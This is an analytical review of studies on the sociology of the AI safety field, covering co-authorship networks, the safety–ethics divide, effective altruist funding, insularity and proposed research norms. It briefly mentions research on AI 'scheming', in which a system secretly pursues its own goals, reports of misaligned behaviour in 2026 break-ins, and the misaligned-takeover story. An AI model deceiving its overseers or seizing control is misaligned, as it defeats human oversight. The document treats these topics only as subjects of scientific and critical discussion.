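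Roytburg and Miller report that the share of links within a camp, 83.1%, is significantly above chance, but they don't give the share expected by chance. It can be estimated from their other figures, which show that 73.5% of links involving a safety author and 68.2% of links involving an ethics author stay within the camp. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every author counted belongs to one camp or the other. Of every 100 links, about 47 then join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross the divide. If the links had formed at random, with each camp keeping its share of them, about 51 would have stayed within a camp. The preference for one's own camp is therefore strong, but Roytburg and Miller's calculation apparently leaves out authors with mixed records, who are the most likely to connect the two camps, or assigns them to a side.

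Roytburg and Miller's other measures show a smaller gap. A chain of up to five co-authorships connects 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% with randomly shuffled labels. With chains of up to seven, pairs from different camps are only one percentage point less likely to be connected than pairs from the same camp, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. Roytburg and Miller also call the ties between the camps fragile, because 88.1% of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 5% of authors. But the figure is still 86.4% with shuffled labels, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general pattern of co-authorship, in which a few prolific people are linked to everyone else.

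Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how papers treat the other field, and describe four modes of engagement:

- In *radical confrontation*, one side tries to discredit the other.
- In *disengagement*, researchers refuse to deal with the disagreement.
- In *compartmentalised coexistence*, they share conferences and panels but talk past one another.
- In *critical bridging*, they work on shared problems while keeping their disagreements in the open.

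A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how much it engaged with the other field's positions, and again on how much it combined the two fields' concerns. Papers that scored below 3 on both scales counted as disengaged, and they made up 95.4% of all papers. Of the other 163, 72 counted as coexisting, 59 as bridging and 32 as confronting.

The 95.4% figure sounds worse than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but a paper about error rates in face recognition may leave out runaway AI because the topic isn't relevant. Without knowing how often researchers in other neighbouring fields discuss one another, it is hard to tell deliberate refusal from ordinary specialisation. The scoring is also uncertain. The authors' own scores for 272 papers at first agreed only modestly with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's reasons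 and changed some of their scores.

The 163 papers are more informative. About a third of both the bridging and the confrontational papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with a tenth of the disengaged ones. The bridging papers use safety methods to examine whose values a system should follow, while the confrontational papers question whether anyone can combine disputed values into a single target. No paper in either group deals with making models robust against attack, but a fifth of the disengaged papers do. When the fields engage, they seldom reject each other's concerns outright. A language model recorded 1,254 stances in these papers towards particular risks and remedies, and 1.4% were rejections.

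Silva and Oduro found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, so safety overtook ethics in 2025. Most of the increase came after 2023. A language model sorted the papers, and its sorting seems consistent, since a second model tested on a sample agreed with it 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to either field.

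Silva and Oduro deliberately define safety narrowly. They matched 4,317 papers with Roytburg and Miller's data and agreed with the earlier sorting on 81% of the ethics papers but only 27% of the safety papers. Most of the remaining safety papers were about the reliability of ordinary systems or about machine learning in general. The 83.1% therefore describes a much wider group than the community in the First Monday study, and many of the people it counts as safety researchers may never have visited an effective altruist forum.

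Even Silva and Oduro's narrower group does not match that community well. Nearly three quarters of its papers are about interpretability (working out how models process information), red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Silva and Oduro take this as a sign that the field neglects the catastrophes it warns about. Another explanation is that such work appears on forums and company websites, which they did not count.

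### Whether safety is more closed than ethics

None of these counts can explain why people work apart. Two researchers may never write together because they disagree about existential risk, trained in different methods or have never met. Ahmed and co-authors describe how forums, grants and prizes could draw people into one circle. Background may also matter. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and found that those with technical backgrounds collaborated less across disciplines and valued research with human participants less.

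But the First Monday study has no comparison group. AI ethics also has its own conferences, and its researchers may favour work by like-minded people. The contributors to the special issue, for example, reviewed one another's papers. Showing that safety is more closed than ethics would require tracing the grants, careers and reviewing of both communities in the same way. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that such research on AI ethics is largely lacking.

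Roytburg and Miller's network data do not show that safety authors keep to themselves more than ethics authors do. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links within their own camp, compared with 68.2% for ethics authors, but the percentages differ only because safety authors have more links in total. With only two camps, every link between them counts towards both totals, so the two must be equally closed after an adjustment for size. When Roytburg and Miller instead linked papers that shared an author, the order reversed, with 46.5% for safety and 61.6% for ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 23.6% of safety pairs but only 15.0% of ethics pairs, which is lower than the 16.9% for pairs from different camps. This suggests that ethics authors are loosely connected to each other more than they are isolated from safety authors.

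Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety, while 60% of safety papers never refer to ethics. Ethics papers were also over four times as likely to be confrontational toward the other field, although this was rare on both sides (26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers). These findings do not support the idea that safety is the more closed field.

Silva and Oduro's figures on where people publish give some support to the claim that safety is more closed than ethics. Only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at ethics conferences, while about two thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the general machine learning and language conferences where safety researchers publish. On balance, though, published papers don't show that safety is more closed. The claim could still be true of the forums and grant programmes that Ahmed and co-authors describe, which none of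 the three studies covers.

### Bridges and power

The best argument for bringing the communities together is that a fix from one can create problems that the other studies. Silva and Oduro list papers showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Engineers may not notice this harm if they build a filter without colleagues who study discrimination, and researchers who discover it afterwards may be unable to fix it. Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that test both whether a model resists attack and whether it treats groups fairly, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also suggest using interpretability tools in audits for bias. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that researchers in both fields already worry about misleading benchmarks, opaque models and weak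 governance.

Silva and Oduro draw a different lesson from the same filters. Researchers published those findings as ethics even though safety methods had caused the harm. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety. Silva and Oduro argue that whether people call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it. They base this on the theorist Sylvia Wynter's claim that Western thought treats the white, bourgeois man as all of humanity. If that is right, a shared benchmark changes little, because the same people still decide which harms prompt action and which research gets funded.

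Some of Silva and Oduro's evidence follows from how the papers were sorted. No safety paper named Black communities, but under the sorting instructions most work on social bias in language models went in the ethics category. The count of three in 254 is better evidence because it covers both categories. The argument about who suffers is weakest for extinction, which would kill everyone. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he said that all other issues cease to matter once humanity is extinct. That claim about severity depends on the probability of extinction. But most safety papers are not about extinction, and it is harder to explain why a chatbot's rude answer should be a safety problem when a medical algorithm that overlooks Black patients is not.

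Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concede much of the argument about power. They recommend bridging only for research problems, and leave open whether the communities or their worldviews can or should come together. They did not study funding, lobbying or geopolitics, which they say may be the main causes of confrontation, and they accept that bridging could weaken regulation where the two sides have incompatible goals. A joint experiment can establish whether a filter harms speakers of a dialect, and both sides would have reason to accept the result, but it can't settle how a foundation should split its budget.

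Published research shows little sign that AI safety is crowding out AI ethics. In Silva and Oduro's data, ethics research grew from about 4.6% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, while safety research also grew, though the ethics share fell to 4.2% at the machine learning and language conferences. The critics have a stronger case on company policy, where most safety frameworks leave out discrimination.

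## Sociological studies of effective altruists, rationalists and safety researchers

Co-authorship data show who works with whom, but not how people in AI safety argue, whose judgement they trust or what happens when someone disagrees. Four other studies address those questions more directly. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compare what effective altruists do about tropical diseases, cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) and AI safety. In *Existential Advocacy* (2024), John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, describes lawyers who want to protect future generations from existential risk. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with people in the field. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological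 Association's 2026 meeting, is about safety research as a kind of expert work.

| Study | Object | Method and sample | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taillandier and colleagues | EA giving in three areas | Three earlier studies with 177 interviews, documents and some observation, then 40 new interviews (15 on AI safety) | Effective altruists use claims to technical expertise to justify and direct their giving, and disagree about what giving should be |
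| Bliss | Legal advocates working on existential risk | 53 interviews, and ethnography inside one organisation | The advocates have developed their own model of lawyering for social change |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | Safety experts' views of the risk and of their own field | 17 interviews, March 2023 to February 2024 | The experts disagreed more than the interviewer expected |
| *A World in which AI Evaluates AI* | Safety work and expertise | Selected experiments, collaboration networks and job advertisements | AI safety lies between established fields, and its ambiguities are productive |

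### Effective altruists in other people's fields

Taillandier and colleagues show how effective altruists' ranking of causes brings them into competition with specialists. In the early 2000s, global health advocates began using the label "neglected tropical diseases" to win money for illnesses such as leprosy and dengue fever, which got far less attention than HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, later director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated what one more dollar of research money would achieve. The estimate grouped the neglected diseases with the other three, on the grounds that those were underfunded too. Dalton had studied philosophy, politics and economics and had never worked on tropical diseases, but Giving What We Can used the results to justify its ranking of charities.

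The effective altruists in the study often admitted that such figures were weak. One, who gave mostly to charities fighting malaria and worms, said that the expected values behind longtermist giving were "kind of like magic numbers". Another said that none of the main advocates for the movement's causes had a professional background in them, but thought that people had largely made up for it. Outside evidence sometimes led to corrections, as in 2012, when Giving What We Can revised its estimate of the value of deworming pills after the health charity Cochrane found serious errors in the figures behind it.

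In the First Monday study, Ahmed and co-authors describe rankings and forecasts only within AI safety, so a reader can't tell whether the fear of extinction produces these habits. This comparison shows that effective altruists have similar habits when they work on parasitic worms. However, a trial can show that a deworming pill does less than people hoped, while no trial can correct Ord's estimate of one in six.

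Some critics regard the movement's turn from poverty to AI as a departure from its commitment to evidence, while Gleiberman argues that its leaders had longtermist aims from the start. Taillandier and colleagues see a continuing argument between one ideal of philanthropy in which independent donors bet on disruptive technology and radical social change, and another in which experts manage steady progress. These ideals justify different and partly incompatible investments, which makes it harder to describe the movement as united. However, 46 of the 61 interviews relevant to AI come from Taillandier's history of transhumanism and date from 2016 to 2021, before the Future Fund and ChatGPT.

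### Dissent among people who share a premise

Bliss observed the Legal Priorities Project, an organisation of legal researchers, from the inside. Its members use formal procedures to choose their goals and strategies, hoping to reduce the effect of cognitive biases. Bliss calls this the "priorities methodology" and thinks it is new in the tradition of lawyering for social change. The project also has an unusual problem of accountability, because future generations can't complain to their lawyers as a tenants' group could.

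Bliss identifies four norms in the advocates' culture, which are uncertainty, deliberative rationality, supportive dissent and epistemic identity. Supportive dissent bears most directly on the charge of monoculture, since a group whose members are supposed to welcome disagreement should be unlikely to become one. But a norm is only what members approve of, and most scholars would say they approve of dissent, probably including the senior colleagues who resisted Cremer and Kemp. The Legal Priorities Project also let an outside researcher in, so it may be more open than organisations that would have refused.

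People can also welcome argument about methods while placing their cause above others. One of Bliss's interviewees said the movement "sort of sits above all social movements" because it tries to preserve everything. Another reported that lawmakers sometimes question this priority, asking how they can think about existential risk when there are so many "crocodiles closer to the boat".

FAR.AI interviewed 17 experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* and found plenty of dissent. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be much like the language models of the time, and four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, at least in part, the story in which a misaligned system takes control of the world, while two rejected it. Five thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, even though worry about safety had helped inspire all three. Nine thought the field relied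 too heavily on abstract arguments such as those in *Superintelligence*.

These are minimum figures, because not every topic came up in every interview. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would tend to exaggerate the disagreement. On the other hand, nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, was available, and several respondents criticised its approach. The experts disagreed about how a catastrophe might happen and how to prevent one, but all of them took AI at least somewhat seriously as an existential risk, so the interviews can't show how the field treats people who doubt the danger.

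### Community or trading zone

*A World in which AI Evaluates AI* places AI safety in a "space between fields", where universities, companies, nonprofits and governments work together although nobody has settled what the work is. This is nearly the opposite of the view of Ahmed and co-authors, who see one coherent community.

Mona Wang and co-authors study AI safety in three ways. They look at how researchers make a speculative danger tangible, for example by building a small version of the situation they fear, or by showing that a model can misbehave at all. They map collaborations and find individuals with mixed credentials who connect universities with companies. They also examine job advertisements, in which organisations have to describe the right candidate for a task they can't fully define. Wang and co-authors treat this vagueness as useful, though critics may take it for immaturity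 or deception. They call the field a "trading zone", the historian Peter Galison's term for places where physicists and engineers cooperated without agreeing on what their shared words meant.

Some of Ahmed's evidence fits a trading zone better than a community. The computer science professors who took Future Fund money without asking what was behind it were trading, and nothing suggests that they shared the Fund's values. But traders can be unequal, and a group of donors that pays for much of the training and research can influence what other people study without persuading them of anything, which is close to what Ahmed fears. Because the researchers hand-picked their experiments and publications, the paper can show that people link these institutions, but not how much of the field works this way.

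### Rationalists

Scholars have done less fieldwork on rationalists than on effective altruists. Taillandier interviewed people from EA, existential risk studies and transhumanism, which all overlap with the rationalist community, but peer-reviewed ethnographies of LessWrong and the groups around it appear to be scarce. Most of the evidence comes from journalists and insiders, and insiders often have friends or grievances in the community.

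To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer has to earn "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. According to Transformer, the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. In a 2023 LessWrong post, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, described why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. They told Krueger that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy.

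Two of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that rationalists' jargon and science-fiction language put newcomers off. Holly Elmore, whom FAR.AI also interviewed, suspected that the rationalists had deliberately kept to themselves so they could work only with like-minded people and keep "dumb" people out. That is one critic's view of their motives. Krueger's account suggests habit and convenience instead, which could isolate a group just as much.

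### Insularity and monoculture

The evidence that AI safety is insular is fairly strong, and much of it comes from people in the field. When FAR.AI's interviewer asked about mistakes, eight of the 17 experts said the field had been too closed to outsiders. Some meant people in AI ethics, and others meant people in universities or the social sciences. In her Transformer article, Celia Ford describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities and often date one another.

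Ford's examples include METR. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies, and it has also hired people from EA funding and recruiting organisations. Despite these ties, METR was blunt in its 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report about how little the report could rule out. Close ties evidently don't prevent criticism, but one review isn't enough to tell how often they soften it.

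Closed review is a more serious problem, because friends may share a mistake even if they argue constantly. But researchers in a hurry have a reason to avoid journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. Conferences also don't guarantee careful scrutiny, since overworked computer science reviewers increasingly delegate their reviews to ChatGPT.

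Ford quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with ape language research fifty years ago. They argue that confirmation bias misled the earlier scientists and could mislead AI safety researchers too, because most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect very powerful AI soon. The break-ins of 2026 make it harder to attribute every report of misaligned behaviour to researchers seeing what they expect, but Anthropic found no concealment in those cases, so they don't resolve the criticism of research on scheming.

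Monoculture is a stronger accusation than insularity, because it means one set of ideas has crowded out the rest. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, is a useful test of that accusation. FAR.AI's experts named it among the research directions that excited them most. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Specialists in language processing complain that the new trainees ignore mainstream conferences and reinvent existing methods.

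Funders and a prominent company can apparently draw many young researchers into one area of research. But Hendrycks is a leading figure in AI safety, and Google DeepMind was already cutting back some of its interpretability work when Ford was writing. A monoculture would not have corrected itself so readily, so the episode looks more like the research fashions that most sciences have.

The field's funding is more uniform than its opinions. Ford reports that Coefficient Giving, the EA-linked funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication that criticised Coefficient's influence. This is evidence against any suspicion that Coefficient silences critics, but it also shows how hard it is to find well-informed critics whom the same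 donors don't support.

People can disagree openly without thinking much for themselves, if they defer to rival leaders. Four of FAR.AI's experts said that people in the field don't think enough for themselves, and one interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that many defer to others "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Everyone's agreement that advanced AI could be catastrophic is also hard to interpret, since many people join the field because of that worry.

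### A larger field

Ahmed told Overthink that the community "wasn't that big" when the team began its research in 2022. It has grown a lot since, as Silva and Oduro showed by counting papers, but a reliable headcount is hard to find. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, grew about twentyfold in three years.

It is less clear where the newcomers come from. Taillandier and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which effective altruists were typically white, male, left of centre and between 25 and 34, and a fifth attended one of the world's top 20 universities. Today's recruits to AI safety may be quite different. One reader, commenting on Ford's article at Transformer, called most of the criticism "a few years out of date". The reader wrote that training programmes used to recruit among rationalists and effective altruists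 because most interested people were there before ChatGPT, but that they now look elsewhere. BlueDot Impact, for example, advertises on LinkedIn.

Another reader said that most MATS scholars now publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants but could pay for only half the projects it wanted to support. Both readers were unnamed and defending the field, so their comments are weak evidence. But the comments fit with Bo and colleagues, who write that AI safety has responded to its critics by taking in broader subjects such as technical AI governance and system safety. The British money also comes from outside EA, although £15 million is about a tenth of what Coefficient had given.

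A field can keep its culture even when many outsiders apply, because more applicants give the selectors more choice. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, and Ford says that a tight circle of EA-aligned donors funds it and similar programmes. Richard Ngo, another of the experts in *Big Picture AI Safety*, said that the field favours people already concerned about AI risk for jobs and grants. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been vetting applicants for a new team, told Ford that choosing someone familiar was "just so much easier" than assessing a stranger.

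The First Monday study's account of the role of forums is more dated than its account of how people enter the field. Forums are less central now that researchers publish over a thousand safety papers a year at major conferences, but newcomers with no interest in EA still go through programmes that EA donors pay for.

### How other researchers use the study

The people the study describes seem to have taken little notice of it. A LessWrong post linking to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* drew three comments. One reader couldn't find the main point, the poster explained that someone else had written the paper, and the third comment was about formatting.

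Academic critics have made more use of the study by Wang and co-authors. Bo and colleagues cite it alongside Gebru and Torres for the charge that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism made the field ideologically homogeneous and excluded outsiders. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Oduro, borrows the study's term "epistemic community" and adds that the community is insular and has developed mainly outside universities. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) cites an earlier version of the study, titled *Building the epistemic community of AI safety*.

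Some of these uses go beyond the evidence. Silva and Oduro describe researchers in alignment, interpretability, evaluation, control and governance as a group united by shared commitments to long-term and catastrophic risk. But the First Monday findings are about people close to an EA fund, and many people who now study interpretability may not have these commitments.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, calls the study an ethnography. Ethnographers normally spend a long time with a group, watching or taking part in what its members do, as Bliss did at the Legal Priorities Project. Ahmed and co-authors describe their work as an analysis of four sites and an "initial landscape" of the culture, and in interviews Ahmed has described tracing grants and reading founding texts. The team also followed discussions on forums, which could count as online observation,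 but "document analysis" seems a better name for most of the work. The team interviewed alignment workers for its other project. The label matters because readers expect an ethnography to show how members treat one another in private, and grants and forum posts are poor evidence of that.

Navaie mainly objects that the study describes a culture without setting any standards for that culture's research. Navaie proposes eight principles, under which researchers would release their data and code unless doing so was dangerous, report failures as well as successes, disclose who paid for the work, and have an independent team try to disprove any major safety claim. Early, exploratory work would face lighter requirements than claims that a company uses to justify releasing a model.

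Navaie examined ten alignment papers to see how far current practice falls short. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result, although nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is so small that the true share of papers with independent checks could be as high as 28%, and Navaie alone did the scoring. Navaie notes that independent replication is also uncommon in ordinary machine learning but did not compare the two fields, so the result can't show that a closed community is to blame.

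In a second exercise, Navaie scored eight influential papers against the principles, though the results are less clear than the text suggests. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the table gives three of the four groups averages of 0.75 or 1 out of 2. The principles that scored zero throughout were full reporting and the careful recording of uncertainty.

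Independent checks would be useful even if AI safety were no more closed than other fields, because they would let outsiders judge a safety claim without first deciding how far to trust the people who made it.
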